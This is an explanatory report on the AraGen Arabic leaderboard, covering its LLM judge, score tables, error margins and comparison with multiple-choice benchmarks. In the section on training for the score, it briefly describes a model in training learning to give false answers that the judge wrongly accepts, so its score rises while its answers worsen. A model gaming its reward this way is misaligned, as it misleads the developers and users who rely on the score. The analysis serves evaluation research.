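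Because the 12-24 set and the models' replies are public, an outside group could check the judge without asking Inception for anything. The following procedure draws on what worked in these studies and on what they lacked:

1. Take 50 answers from each of the four tasks. A purely random sample of 200 from the 03-25 set would have only about 24 safety answers and 18 on spelling and grammar. The sample should include strong and weak models, and some from the judge's own developer.
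2. Have two Arabic speakers score every answer separately on the six dimensions, and ask a third to settle disagreements. Hide the models' names and the judge's scores from them. Dialect answers need raters who speak that dialect. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026), for example, assigned two raters to each of its four dialects and kept the models' identities from them.
3. Calculate kappa between the two people, and then between the judge and each of them. The first figure shows how much agreement it is reasonable to expect.
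4. Calculate the signed error for every task and model.
5. Add a true but unnecessary paragraph to about 20 correct answers and have the judge score both versions. Conciseness should fall and correctness should stay the same.

If each answer takes five minutes, two raters would need about 33 hours in total. That is a reasonable amount of work for a leaderboard that companies cite in their technical reports.

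Kappa and signed error are best read together because either one alone can mislead. In the earlier example with a kappa of 0.46, the judge and the human each passed 60 of 100 answers, so the judge was neither lenient nor strict overall. A judge that passed all 60 answers the human passed and 23 of the 40 the human failed would have almost the same kappa, 0.47, but a pass rate of 83%.

*The Culture Within* (2026), a study of cultural reasoning in language models, shows how to report such a check, giving both how often its judges disagreed with people and in which direction. Its two judges agreed with about 86% of 105 human labels, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.73. People accepted 59% of the responses and the judges only about 49%, and the judge was stricter in most disagreements.

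For a ranking, the most useful figure is the difference between two models' signed errors. If the judge overrates one model by six points and another by one, the first gets a false five-point advantage. Fifty answers per task are too few to detect such small differences. If the judge and a person agree on 80% of 50 answers, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, and 200 answers would only halve it. The check could reveal a serious bias in one task, but detecting a bias of two or three points would take a far larger sample.

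### Replacing the judge

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and AI companies withdraw old models to free computing capacity for new ones. Once Anthropic stops serving a model, Inception can't use it to mark new answers, and nobody can reproduce the old scores.

It is unclear which model judges v3. The report on *Jais 2*, which still used AraGen in 2026, does not name the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had marked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answers by March 2025, so if a different model marked Jais 2's answers, some of Jais 2's lead over Qwen could come from the change of judge.

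The safest way to change judges is to run both for a while. Inception would have the old and new judges score the same stored answers, then compare each judge's scores with the human ratings from the check above. For ten models on 12-24, the scoring takes 2,790 requests per judge. Inception has already made a similar comparison of its two judge prompts.

Adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not convert the old scores to the new judge's scale. In AraGen's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored AceGPT 20 points higher than GPT-4o-mini did and Aya 2 points lower, so no single correction could fit both. Inception would need to replace all the old scores with the new judge's and publish how much each model's score changed. If the old judge is no longer available, Inception can still use its stored scores for the comparison, as long as it kept the exact answers that the old judge marked.

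The new judge should agree with the raters at least as well as the old one does, and its signed errors should be similar across models. A higher kappa alone isn't enough, because a judge that is more accurate on average but scores one company's models too high could make the ranking worse.

AraGen could bar judges from marking their own company's models, as Abdoli and colleagues did. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but AraGen would then need at least two judges, and some models would get the more lenient one. In the Egyptian and Iraqi study, the signed errors of GPT-5.4 and Qwen Plus differed by nearly 8 points, more than enough to reorder close competitors. Two judges from companies with no model on the leaderboard could mark every model, though few companies qualify. Otherwise, Inception could compare the judges' scores on models both are allowed to mark, estimate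 how much stricter one judge is, and adjust for the difference.

An openly released judge, such as Llama 3.1 405B, one of AraGen's original candidates, would solve the problem of retirement, because Inception could store the model's files and run the same version for years. Running a model of that size costs more than sending a few hundred requests to a company's servers. Inception would also still need to repeat the human check from time to time, because a judge that is good enough for today's answers may miss the subtler mistakes of later models.

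## Reading the leaderboard table

The most detailed AraGen results that Inception has published cover ten leading models and date from March 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the table is a good exercise in reading AraGen but a poor guide to choosing a model. It uses the 03-25 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge and the revised judge prompt, called SP2. All figures are percentages:

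| Rank | Model | Correct | Complete | Concise | Helpful | Honest | Harmless | 3C3H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o1 | 75.88 | 70.98 | 51.25 | 72.55 | 75.25 | 75.59 | 70.25 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 63.14 | 56.67 | 39.95 | 59.66 | 61.79 | 63.06 | 57.38 |
| 3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.25 | 58.53 | 34.49 | 60.39 | 61.40 | 62.18 | 56.54 |
| 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.49 | 56.67 | 39.14 | 58.60 | 58.50 | 60.20 | 55.60 |
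| 5 | o3-mini | 56.08 | 52.35 | 36.72 | 53.53 | 55.10 | 56.00 | 51.63 |
| 6 | DeepSeek | 57.55 | 53.92 | 25.61 | 54.95 | 56.42 | 57.55 | 51.00 |
| 7 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48.92 | 44.51 | 32.40 | 46.67 | 47.38 | 48.85 | 44.79 |
| 8 | o1-mini | 47.55 | 46.76 | 28.04 | 46.27 | 46.67 | 47.40 | 43.78 |
| 9 | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.82 | 47.55 | 19.73 | 46.59 | 47.11 | 48.75 | 43.09 |
| 10 | GPT-4o-mini | 45.10 | 40.88 | 27.60 | 42.06 | 43.58 | 44.51 | 40.62 |

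The 3C3H score is the average of the six columns before it. For o1, a model from OpenAI that reasons at length before it answers, the sum is:

(75.88 + 70.98 + 51.25 + 72.55 + 75.25 + 75.59) / 6 = 70.25

The correctness column is the easiest to interpret. o1's 75.88% is 258 of the 340 questions. GPT-4o's 63.14% comes to 214⅔ questions. The fraction is probably not a mistake, because a model can earn part of a question in a follow-up interaction, where the first reply counts for two thirds and the second for one third.

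### How good the correct answers were

The zeroing rule makes the other five columns easy to misread. For example, o1's harmlessness score is a quarter below the maximum, mostly because of wrong answers rather than offensive ones.

Dividing a column by correctness removes the wrong answers. For o1's harmlessness, 75.59 / 75.88 = 99.6%, so its correct answers got almost full marks. The same division for all ten models gives the average rating of each model's correct answers, in percent:

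| Model | Complete | Concise | Helpful | Honest | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 93.5 | 67.5 | 95.6 | 99.2 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o | 89.8 | 63.3 | 94.5 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.0 | 55.4 | 97.0 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.7 | 64.7 | 96.9 | 96.7 | 99.5 |
| o3-mini | 93.3 | 65.5 | 95.5 | 98.3 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek | 93.7 | 44.5 | 95.5 | 98.0 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 91.0 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
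| o1-mini | 98.3 | 59.0 | 97.3 | 98.1 | 99.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.4 | 40.4 | 95.4 | 96.5 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.6 | 61.2 | 93.3 | 96.6 | 98.7 |

Only conciseness separates the models clearly. On the judge's original scale from 1 to 5, correct answers averaged 3.7 for o1, 2.8 for DeepSeek and 2.6 for Qwen. Completeness varies a little. About one in ten of GPT-4o's correct answers left part of the question unanswered, compared with one in 60 for o1-mini.

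The models barely differ in the honesty and harmlessness columns. The largest difference in honesty, between o1 and Qwen, is about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. A buyer who chose o1 for its much higher honesty percentage, 75.25% against Qwen's 47.11%, would in effect be choosing it for its accuracy.

One weakness of the division is that each model's ratings cover a different set of questions. o1's ratings come from about 258 questions and GPT-4o-mini's from about 153, and the extra questions are probably harder. If harder questions call for longer answers, the table is slightly unfair to o1 on conciseness.

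### Why the columns rise and fall together

After three months of results, Inception reported that the dimensions were "almost perfectly correlated", except for conciseness in most models. The ten models above show the same pattern. Their correctness scores have a correlation of 0.99 with completeness and more than 0.99 with helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but only 0.84 with conciseness.

The zeroing rule by itself produces much of the correlation between correctness and the other scores, so the correlation isn't enough to conclude that accurate models are also more helpful and less harmful. Suppose the judge ignored the text and scored the helpfulness of each correct answer by rolling a five-sided die. Wrong answers would still score zero, so models with more correct answers would still have higher helpfulness scores. With ten models as far apart in correctness as these, the random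 helpfulness scores would typically have a correlation of about 0.95 with correctness.

The rest of the correlation arises because the judge gave nearly every correct answer close to full marks on four of the other dimensions, which makes those columns almost copies of the correctness column. Inception offers a tool that draws heatmaps of the correlations for any set of models. These would be more informative if the tool used only correct answers, because they would then show whether a correct answer that is also concise tends to be more or less helpful.

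For most purposes, a reader needs only correctness and the average conciseness of the correct answers. Completeness is useful when two models are close on both.

### When brevity decides a rank

DeepSeek's model answered more questions correctly than OpenAI's o3-mini, 57.55% against 56.08%. It was also ahead on completeness, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, yet o3-mini ranks higher:

| Column | DeepSeek | o3-mini | Difference |
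|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 57.55 | 56.08 | +1.47 |
| Completeness | 53.92 | 52.35 | +1.57 |
| Conciseness | 25.61 | 36.72 | −11.11 |
| Helpfulness | 54.95 | 53.53 | +1.42 |
| Honesty | 56.42 | 55.10 | +1.32 |
| Harmlessness | 57.55 | 56.00 | +1.55 |
| **3C3H** | **51.00** | **51.63** | **−0.63** |

DeepSeek's five small leads total 7.33 points, less than its 11.11-point deficit on conciseness. A reader who doesn't mind long answers can average only the other five columns, which puts DeepSeek ahead.

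Conciseness also decided the order of two Claude models when the judge marked the same questions with the original prompt, SP1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored 59.31% on correctness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.08 points higher overall, and conciseness accounted for 0.96 of those points.

### Close ranks are ties

DeepSeek's lead over o3-mini in correctness amounts to five questions out of 340, so o3-mini could easily have come out ahead on a different set of 340.

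The usual way to estimate this uncertainty is to treat the questions as a random sample of all those that Inception might have written. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model answers 60% of 340 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 340) = 0.052, or about ±5 percentage points. The margin for the 3C3H score is similar, because most of that score depends on whether the answer is correct.

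When two models answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores. The margin of error for the difference between their scores therefore depends on how often one model is right and the other wrong. If two models with similar scores differ in this way on 20% of the questions, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.20 / 340), or a little under 5 points. If they differ on 48%, as expected when each scores 60% and their results are unrelated, the margin is more than 7 points.

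By this standard, the March 2025 table supports sorting the ten models into three groups better than ranking them individually. o1 is clearly first, nearly 13 points ahead of GPT-4o. The next five models score between 51.0% and 57.4%, and the last four between 40.6% and 44.8%. GPT-4o may really be better than DeepSeek, which is 6.4 points behind, but GPT-4o and the two Claude Sonnet models are within 1.8 points of each other, so their order means very little.

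Scores for single tasks are much less certain. A model that scores 80% on the 40 safety questions has a margin of error of about 12 points, and one that scores 60% on the 30 spelling and grammar questions has a margin of about 18. Reducing the margin on the whole test to one point would take about 9,200 questions, 27 times as many as 03-25 has.

### New questions and a new prompt

A score depends on the question set and the judge prompt as well as on the model. Inception tested how much these matter by comparing the ten models' results under SP1 and SP2 on the 03-25 questions, and then comparing the old questions and prompt with the new ones. Its tables also allow a third comparison, in which only the questions change. These are the 3C3H scores, with ranks in brackets:

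| Model | 12-24, SP1 | 03-25, SP1 | 03-25, SP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 82.67 (1) | 69.49 (1) | 70.25 (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.74 (2) | 54.29 (3) | 55.60 (4) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.71 (3) | 53.21 (4) | 56.54 (3) |
| GPT-4o | 73.89 (4) | 56.10 (2) | 57.38 (2) |
| DeepSeek | 71.28 (5) | 47.82 (6) | 51.00 (6) |
| o3-mini | 70.91 (6) | 51.65 (5) | 51.63 (5) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66.40 (7) | 43.62 (7) | 44.79 (7) |
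| o1-mini | 64.95 (8) | 43.60 (8) | 43.78 (8) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.40 (9) | 40.96 (10) | 40.62 (10) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.58 (10) | 42.18 (9) | 43.09 (9) |

The prompt made little difference to the totals. Seven of the ten scores moved by less than 1.3 points, and the only change in rank was a swap between the two Claude Sonnet models. Inception took this as evidence of good reproducibility as long as the judge stays the same, and expected larger changes with weaker judges.

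Two changes partly cancel out in the totals, however. With SP2, the judge became more lenient on conciseness but stricter on completeness. The completeness of correct answers fell for all ten models, by 0.4 to 7 points. GPT-4o-mini's score fell the most, from 97.6% to 90.6%. The new prompt changed what counted as a complete answer, which a developer comparing single columns across the two prompts could mistake for a change in the model.

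The new questions had a far larger effect, lowering scores by 13 to 25 points with the prompt unchanged. Inception describes 03-25 as much harder. In the full comparison, o1 had the smallest drop of the ten models, from 82.67% to 70.25%.

GPT-4o rose from fourth place to second. Inception called this a sudden jump and said it was investigating. It also described the model's performance as markedly improved, but GPT-4o's score fell by 16.5 points, less than the scores of the models around it. The table's middle column shows that GPT-4o was already second on the new questions with the old prompt, so the revised prompt can't have caused the jump.

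The new questions may have suited GPT-4o better, or the change may be due to chance. GPT-4o went from 4.9 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 1.8 ahead, a swing of 6.6 points. If the two models differ on a fifth of the questions in each set, the margin of error for such a swing is about 7 points.

### What survives a change of version

The order of the models is fairly similar in the first and last columns, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Six models changed places, all with neighbours or near neighbours, and the last four stayed in the last four places. Readers can therefore compare broad positions across the two versions.

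Scores on 12-24 can't be compared with scores on 03-25. A score of 60% would rank below all ten models in the table on 12-24 but second on 03-25 with SP2. There is no fixed conversion between them, because the full change lowered o1's score by 12 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 23.

The average conciseness of correct answers depends heavily on the questions. o1's average rose from 37.4% on 12-24 to 62.9% on 03-25 with the same prompt, and to 67.5% with SP2. The model hadn't been retrained to write more briefly, so the new questions must have led to shorter answers or made the judge accept longer ones. DeepSeek and Qwen have the two lowest averages on both sets, and that consistent ranking is better evidence about their style than either percentage alone.

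Tracking progress between versions requires models that Inception has tested on both. If a new model beats GPT-4o by 10 points on one version and an older model trailed GPT-4o by 10 on the previous version, the new model is probably better. The comparison is more reliable with several reference models, since GPT-4o's position changed between versions.

### Margins and rank spreads in v3

At launch, the leaderboard displayed each score as a single number, as the code for Inception's *AraGen Leaderboard* shows. With v3, Inception added a 95% margin for the 3C3H score and a "rank spread", the range of places a model could plausibly occupy.

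The intervals come from bootstrapping, the resampling mentioned earlier. Software draws questions at random from the set, putting each one back after drawing it, until it has drawn as many as the set contains. Some questions therefore appear several times and others not at all. The software then averages the model's scores on the drawn questions and repeats the procedure many times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these averages.

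To find a model's best rank, the leaderboard's code compares the top of its interval with the other models' ordinary scores. For its worst rank, it uses the bottom of the interval. The March 2025 results had no published intervals, but assuming a margin of ±5 points for every model shows how the method works:

| Model | 3C3H | Rank spread | Spread as the code would display it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70.25 | 1 | 1–2 |
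| GPT-4o | 57.38 | 2–4 | 2–5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.54 | 2–5 | 2–6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.60 | 2–6 | 2–7 |
| o3-mini | 51.63 | 3–6 | 3–7 |
| DeepSeek | 51.00 | 4–6 | 4–7 |
| the last four models | 44.79 to 40.62 | 7–10 | 7–10 |

The last two columns differ because Inception's code contains a small error. When it counts how many scores are above the bottom of a model's interval, it includes that model's own score. The worst rank therefore comes out one place too low, except at the end of the table, where the code caps it at last place. Even a model far ahead of the rest would have a spread of 1–2.

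The method also varies one model's score at a time and keeps the others at their ordinary values. This ignores the uncertainty in the other scores, but also the fact that all the models answer the same questions, which makes the gaps between them steadier than the separate intervals suggest. Testing the gap between two models directly would be a better way to decide whether one beats the other, though the spreads are still a clear improvement on ranks alone.

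The leaderboard doesn't show margins for the six components or for the tasks, where readers need them most. Its task table ranks models by question answering, so a model's rank there can differ from its overall rank. If a visitor filters the task table, for example by model size, the code renumbers the remaining models from 1. A claim that a model ranks "first" on a task may therefore mean first among models of its size.

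### A misleading row from 2026

The latest AraGen figures available are in a February 2026 copy of Inception's leaderboard page. The page has two similar 3C3H tables, and the original page's code shows that the first is for AraGen and the second for HindiGen, its Hindi counterpart. The AraGen row, labelled Mistral-Small-24B, lists a rank of 10, a rank spread of 11–14 and a 3C3H score of 84.29% with a margin of ±2.98.

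These figures can't all belong to one model. A spread always includes the model's own rank, so a model in tenth place can't have eleventh as its best possible rank. The page's instruction-following table has a similar error. It lists 72.5% for Command R7B, a small Cohere model, but in March 2025 Inception reported 56.4% for that model and 72.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led the table.

The copied rows thus seem to combine cells from different models, so the 84.29% is not reliable as a score for Mistral-Small. The earlier estimate that safety questions make up about 72% of v3 is also invalid, because it assumed the overall score and the two task scores came from the same model.

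Some of the row is still usable. The six component scores average exactly 84.29%, so they and the total probably belong together. Correctness and harmlessness are both 90.65%, which suggests that the zeroing rule still applies in v3. If the numbers come from the top of the table, as they do in the instruction-following case, 84.29% was the leading score in February 2026.

The 14-point rise from o1's 70.25% doesn't measure how much the best model has improved, because the questions and the mix of tasks have changed, and the judge may have too. The code for the first leaderboard reads only scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Inception's code for v3 accepts scores from any judge and gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example.

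### Training a model to raise its score

Inception hopes that developers will optimise for 3C3H, using carefully chosen training data, and so build better models. The March 2025 results show where they could gain points. The following table divides up the points that DeepSeek and o1 lost out of 100:

| Reason for the loss | DeepSeek | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 42.45 | 24.12 |
| Correct but not concise | 5.32 | 4.11 |
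| Correct but incomplete | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Correct but less than fully helpful | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Correct but less than fully honest | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Correct but less than fully harmless | 0 | 0.05 |
| **Total** | **49.00** | **29.75** |

Improving accuracy can raise a model's score by far the most, but it is hard, and training a model to be concise is probably much easier. If DeepSeek's correct answers had been as concise as o1's, it would have scored 2.2 points higher and passed o3-mini. It would have needed eight or nine more correct answers to gain those points through accuracy alone.

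Whether a shorter answer is better depends on what it leaves out. Inception singled out SILMA-9B, a further-trained version of Google's Gemma-2-9B. SILMA was more concise than other open models, including larger ones, but less helpful than Gemma and weaker on other dimensions. People also rated SILMA poorly in BALSAM, where it came 18th of 21 models. These results suggest that training for brevity can make a model worse, although the further training may have harmed SILMA in ways unrelated to length.

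The trade-off may be avoidable. Inception cites OpenAI, which described GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, as more concise than GPT-4 and equally helpful. But this was OpenAI's account of its own product, and GPT-4.5 was a newer model, so it doesn't show that the same model could have become more concise without becoming less helpful.

Training directly on the judge's scores would cause further problems. Group Relative Policy Optimization, for instance, needs some replies to a question to score higher than others. If every reply is wrong, all of them score zero and the model learns nothing from that question, even if one reply politely admitted ignorance and another was an insult, so training for harmlessness would need a separate reward.

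Training would also exploit the judge's mistakes. A model in training produces many replies and learns from the ones that score well, so if the judge tends to accept a certain kind of false answer, the model will learn to give that kind more often. Its 3C3H score could then rise while its answers got worse. A developer could detect this by having Arabic speakers, or at least a judge from another company, score answers from before and after training.

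Inception's Arabic IFEval tests whether models can follow instructions about length, such as a limit of 120 words. A program checks whether the answer complies, so bias in a judge's scores can't distort the result. If a model can keep to such limits, its users can choose between a short answer and a full one, which is more useful than making every answer short to get a higher score from the judge.

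## Comparing AraGen with multiple-choice leaderboards

AraGen's makers argue that multiple-choice scores show little about how a model performs with users. If so, AraGen and the multiple-choice leaderboards should rank the same models differently, and AraGen's ranking should be closer to Arabic speakers' preferences. Published results allow a comparison of the rankings, but there is much less evidence about which ranking Arabic speakers would agree with.

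### How likelihood scoring works

In likelihood scoring, the model assigns each option a probability of coming next after the question, and the option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer.

Suppose the question is ما عاصمة المغرب؟, or "What is the capital of Morocco?" These are invented probabilities for three models:

| Continuation | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
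| أ (Casablanca) | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| ب (Rabat) | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.0004 |
| ج (Fez) | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| د (Marrakesh) | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| anything else | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.9992 |

All three models get full marks because each gives Rabat the highest probability of the four options. Model B gives it nearly all the probability. Model A would pick Casablanca almost a third of the time if it sampled its answers from these probabilities. Model C would almost certainly write something other than the four options, perhaps the start of a long explanation, so its mark depends on probabilities that would hardly ever affect its reply.

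Some tests compare the probabilities of the options' full text instead of their letters. This puts long options at a disadvantage, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. If the correct option has four pieces with a probability of 0.5 each, its total is 0.0625, which is lower than that of a wrong option with a single piece at 0.1. Normalised likelihood corrects for this, usually by dividing the logarithm of the total by the option's length. The correct option then scores higher, with ln(0.0625) / 4 = −0.69 against ln(0.1) / 1 = −2.30 for the wrong one.

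### Choosing an answer and writing one

When a model picks Rabat from a list of options, its score doesn't show whether it could have named the city without the list, whether it can explain the answer, or how long its reply would be. The model also can't decline to answer, because "I don't know" isn't among the options. AraGen gives no credit for declining, but readers can see which models decline by looking at its published replies.

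Guessing also raises multiple-choice scores. A model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from four options scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average, so a model that knows only 47% of the answers would score about 60%. Guessing helps much less on AraGen, where a model that doesn't know who founded Kairouan is unlikely to guess the right name.

Scores can fall sharply when models have to produce an answer themselves. On Stanford CRFM's enterprise leaderboard, which adapts finance questions from English textbooks, the best model scored 100% when it chose from three options and 87.7% when it marked statements true or false. When models had to calculate and write a number, none scored above 75.3%. The calculation questions are also harder, so the lack of options explains only part of the drop.

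*Jais 3* adds the objection that likelihood scoring gives reasoning models no chance to work through a problem before answering, which matters more with each new generation of models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is probably affected. In *Jais 2*, it averages 28.58% on six Arabic multiple-choice tests, the lowest of 26 models and ten points below a model a fifth of its size. On one test with four options, it scores 23.35%, below the 25% expected from guessing. It may simply be weak in Arabic, but it could also be in Model C's position.

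### Why developers still use likelihood scoring

Likelihood scoring takes little compute, so tests can be much longer. ArabicMMLU, a set of school exam questions from eight Arab countries, has 13,727 questions after a recent clean-up. A score of 60% has a margin of error of about ±0.8 percentage points on ArabicMMLU, compared with nearly ±6 on AraGen-12-24, which has 279 questions.

The results are also repeatable. Anyone who runs the same model with the same prompt and software should get the same score, though rounding differences can occasionally change the result when two answers are nearly tied. Scoring uses no judge that could bias the ranking or, if retired, make old scores impossible to reproduce.

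The method also works on base models, so developers can follow a model's progress before training it to hold a conversation. But it needs the model's probabilities, which companies with closed models rarely provide in full.

### OALL and its second version

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), an Abu Dhabi research institute that also develops the Falcon models, built OALL with support from Hugging Face. TII's *Introducing the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard* (2024) gives normalised likelihood as the main measure for all tasks. The tasks came from TII's AlGhafa collection (11 native Arabic datasets and 11 translated ones), the 58 native datasets in ACVA, and translations of two exam-style tests, MMLU and EXAMS. Much of the leaderboard therefore tested Arabic with questions first written in another language.

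OALL2 followed on 24 March 2025, a day before Inception announced AraGen 03-25. AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, describe it as a response to saturation, which occurs when so many models score near the top of a test that it no longer separates them. OALL2 uses mostly native Arabic material in seven tests:

| Test | Content | Format |
|---|---|---|
| AlGhafa | reading comprehension and text classification | multiple choice |
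| EXAMS | high-school exams | multiple choice |
| ArabicMMLU | school exams from Arab countries | multiple choice |
| MMLU-HT | human translation of an English knowledge test | multiple choice |
| MadinahQA | Arabic language and grammar | multiple choice |
| AraTrust | truthfulness and safety | multiple choice |
| ALRAGE | questions about supplied passages | written answers, marked by a judge |

ALRAGE brings OALL2 a little closer to AraGen by having the model write its answers. The model bases them on passages it is given, as a chatbot does when it searches a company's documents. This tests whether the model can use a source, while most AraGen questions require it to recall facts.

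AraTrust has 522 questions in eight areas, 13 times as many as the safety part of AraGen 03-25. Its questions include direct and indirect attempts to get help with something harmful, and harmless requests that contain sensitive words. But the model only has to recognise the right option. It could choose the refusal when asked how to break into a neighbour's wireless network, yet still give instructions in a chat.

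Ali El Filali is first author on the multiple-choice leaderboards OALL and OALL2, and also on AraGen, the alternative to them.

### HELM Arabic without the thinking

Stanford CRFM used the same seven tests for HELM Arabic but ran them differently. Models got no worked examples in the prompt, and each subset contributed at most 1,000 randomly chosen questions so that the largest subsets wouldn't dominate. HELM Arabic also ranks closed models, so the models presumably write the letter of their chosen answer instead of supplying probabilities.

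Stanford CRFM turned off reasoning in every model that allows it and excluded the models that can't run without it. This compares the remaining models on equal terms, but users normally leave reasoning on. The rule later kept Google's Gemini 3 models off the enterprise leaderboard too. AraGen doesn't have this restriction, and o1, a reasoning model, led its table in March 2025.

HELM Arabic's partner, Arabic.AI, also has a model in the ranking. The model came first overall and had the best score on six of the seven tests. Inception's double role in AraGen is therefore not unusual, but HELM Arabic's results are easier to check because Stanford CRFM publishes every request and response.

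In June 2026, Stanford CRFM corrected a bug that had removed the reading passages from some ArabicMMLU and MadinahQA questions. The bug affected the scores only slightly, but it shows a limit of repeatability, since rerunning the faulty version would have produced the same wrong scores.

### Faults in the questions

The accuracy of a multiple-choice test also depends on its answer key. *Jais 3* gives an example from ArabicMMLU, where the answer key lists the number of NATO members as 15, although the alliance now has 32. A model with up-to-date knowledge loses a point on that question.

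AlQadi and colleagues at TII looked for such faults before building their own leaderboard, QIMMA. Two large open models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, checked each question against ten yes-or-no criteria. If either model gave a question fewer than seven points, or the two disagreed significantly, native Arabic speakers reviewed it and decided whether to keep it.

The audit removed 588 of about 52,000 questions, or 1.1%. Of these, 436 came from ArabicMMLU (3.1% of its questions) and none came from AraTrust. In some ArabicMMLU subjects, the reviewers discarded more than 80% of the questions, so a model's score in those subjects meant almost nothing.

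The most serious faults were in the answers. Some answer keys were wrong or empty, and some questions had no correct option. Other questions contained garbled text or referred to a missing table. A few questions in ArabCulture, a test of everyday customs, had a stereotype about a whole nation or gender as the correct answer, so a model could lose points for not choosing it.

The audit for *Jais 3* removed a much larger share, 5.3%, but it covered a different selection of tests, and three language models decided what to remove. People in the QIMMA audit saw only the questions that the software had flagged, so they would have missed any fault that both models overlooked. The true rate of faulty questions in QIMMA's sources could therefore be higher than 1.1%.

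A fault rate of 3% won't overturn a ranking by itself, because every model answers the same faulty questions. It matters when models are a point apart or when a buyer looks at a single subject. Faulty questions affect AraGen more in one respect, because its test is short and each question makes up a larger share of it.

AlQadi and colleagues credit AraGen with wholly native content but not with quality validation or public outputs. This is too harsh on outputs, because Inception published the models' replies to AraGen 12-24 in March 2025. QIMMA itself scores written answers with BERTScore, which correlated at only 0.18 with people's ratings in the BALSAM study. Careful questions can't make up for poor scoring, though QIMMA's version of BERTScore uses an Arabic model and may do better.

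### Thirteen models on both tests

*Jais 2* provides the most direct comparison. Its authors tested models on OALL2, leaving out ALRAGE, and on AraGen-12-24. Because they dropped the judge-scored part, this compares multiple choice with written answers. Thirteen models appear in both tables:

| Model | OALL2 average (%) | AraGen 3C3H (%) | OALL2 rank | AraGen rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 70B | 79.36 | 70.71 | 1 | 1 |
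| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.23 | 61.29 | 2 | 3 |
| Jais 2 8B | 72.40 | 58.64 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.20 | 62.58 | 4 | 2 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 68.97 | 53.16 | 5 | 5 (tied) |
| ALLaM-7B preview | 67.29 | 53.16 | 6 | 5 (tied) |
| Command R7B Arabic | 65.59 | 49.18 | 7 | 8 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 63.84 | 47.28 | 8 | 11 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 58.41 | 48.29 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.30 | 47.46 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.16 | 51.74 | 11 | 7 |
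| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.60 | 37.83 | 12 | 13 |
| Jais-adapted-7B | 50.03 | 39.42 | 13 | 12 |

The AraGen table has two versions of ALLaM. These figures use the first, but the rank correlation between OALL2 and AraGen is 0.91 with either. Of the 78 pairs of models, OALL2 and AraGen put 68 in the same order and nine in opposite orders, and one pair is tied on AraGen. The two AraGen versions had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, so switching to OALL2 seems to change the order of models about as much as switching to a new set of AraGen questions. However, the 0.93 comes from a different group of models.

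The two tests agree partly because the models vary in size, and the three with about 70 billion parameters beat almost all the others on both. Among the ten smaller models, the correlation is 0.83. Thirteen models is also a small sample, so the true correlation for models like these could plausibly be as low as 0.7.

The largest differences in rank are for Gemma-2-9B, which is four places higher on AraGen than on OALL2, and Falcon-H1-7B, which is three places lower. Falcon is 8.7 points ahead of Gemma on OALL2 but 4.5 behind on AraGen, the largest AraGen gap among the nine reversed pairs. With 279 questions, a gap of about 5 points can easily arise by chance, so none of the reversals is firm evidence that the tests measure different things.

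Falcon and Gemma answered almost the same share of AraGen's questions correctly, 56.4% and 58.9%. But on the judge's five-point scale, Falcon's correct answers averaged 4.2 for helpfulness, the lowest of the 13 models, against 4.9 for Gemma's. Helpfulness accounts for half of the gap between their 3C3H scores. If the judge was right, Falcon often gave correct answers in a less useful form, which OALL2 couldn't have measured.

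Jais 2 8B and Llama-3.3-70B score within two points of each other on OALL2, and their correctness scores on AraGen differ by a single question. Their conciseness scores are much further apart. Llama's correct answers averaged 3.0 out of 5 for conciseness, while Jais's averaged 1.7, the lowest of the 13 models. A company choosing between them for short replies on a phone could not see this difference in their OALL2 scores.

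The Jais team ran both tests on public questions, so neither first place is a blind result.

### Fine-tuning that helps on only one test

TII encouraged developers to fine-tune OALL's leading models and reach first place. Such training can make a ranking misleading if it raises a model's score without improving its replies.

AraGen's makers reported a possible difference between AraGen and likelihood leaderboards such as OALL when they added DeepSeek-V3 and 12 other models to AraGen. Qwentile2.5-32B, a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored lower on AraGen than the original, whereas they had seen further-trained models do better on likelihood leaderboards.

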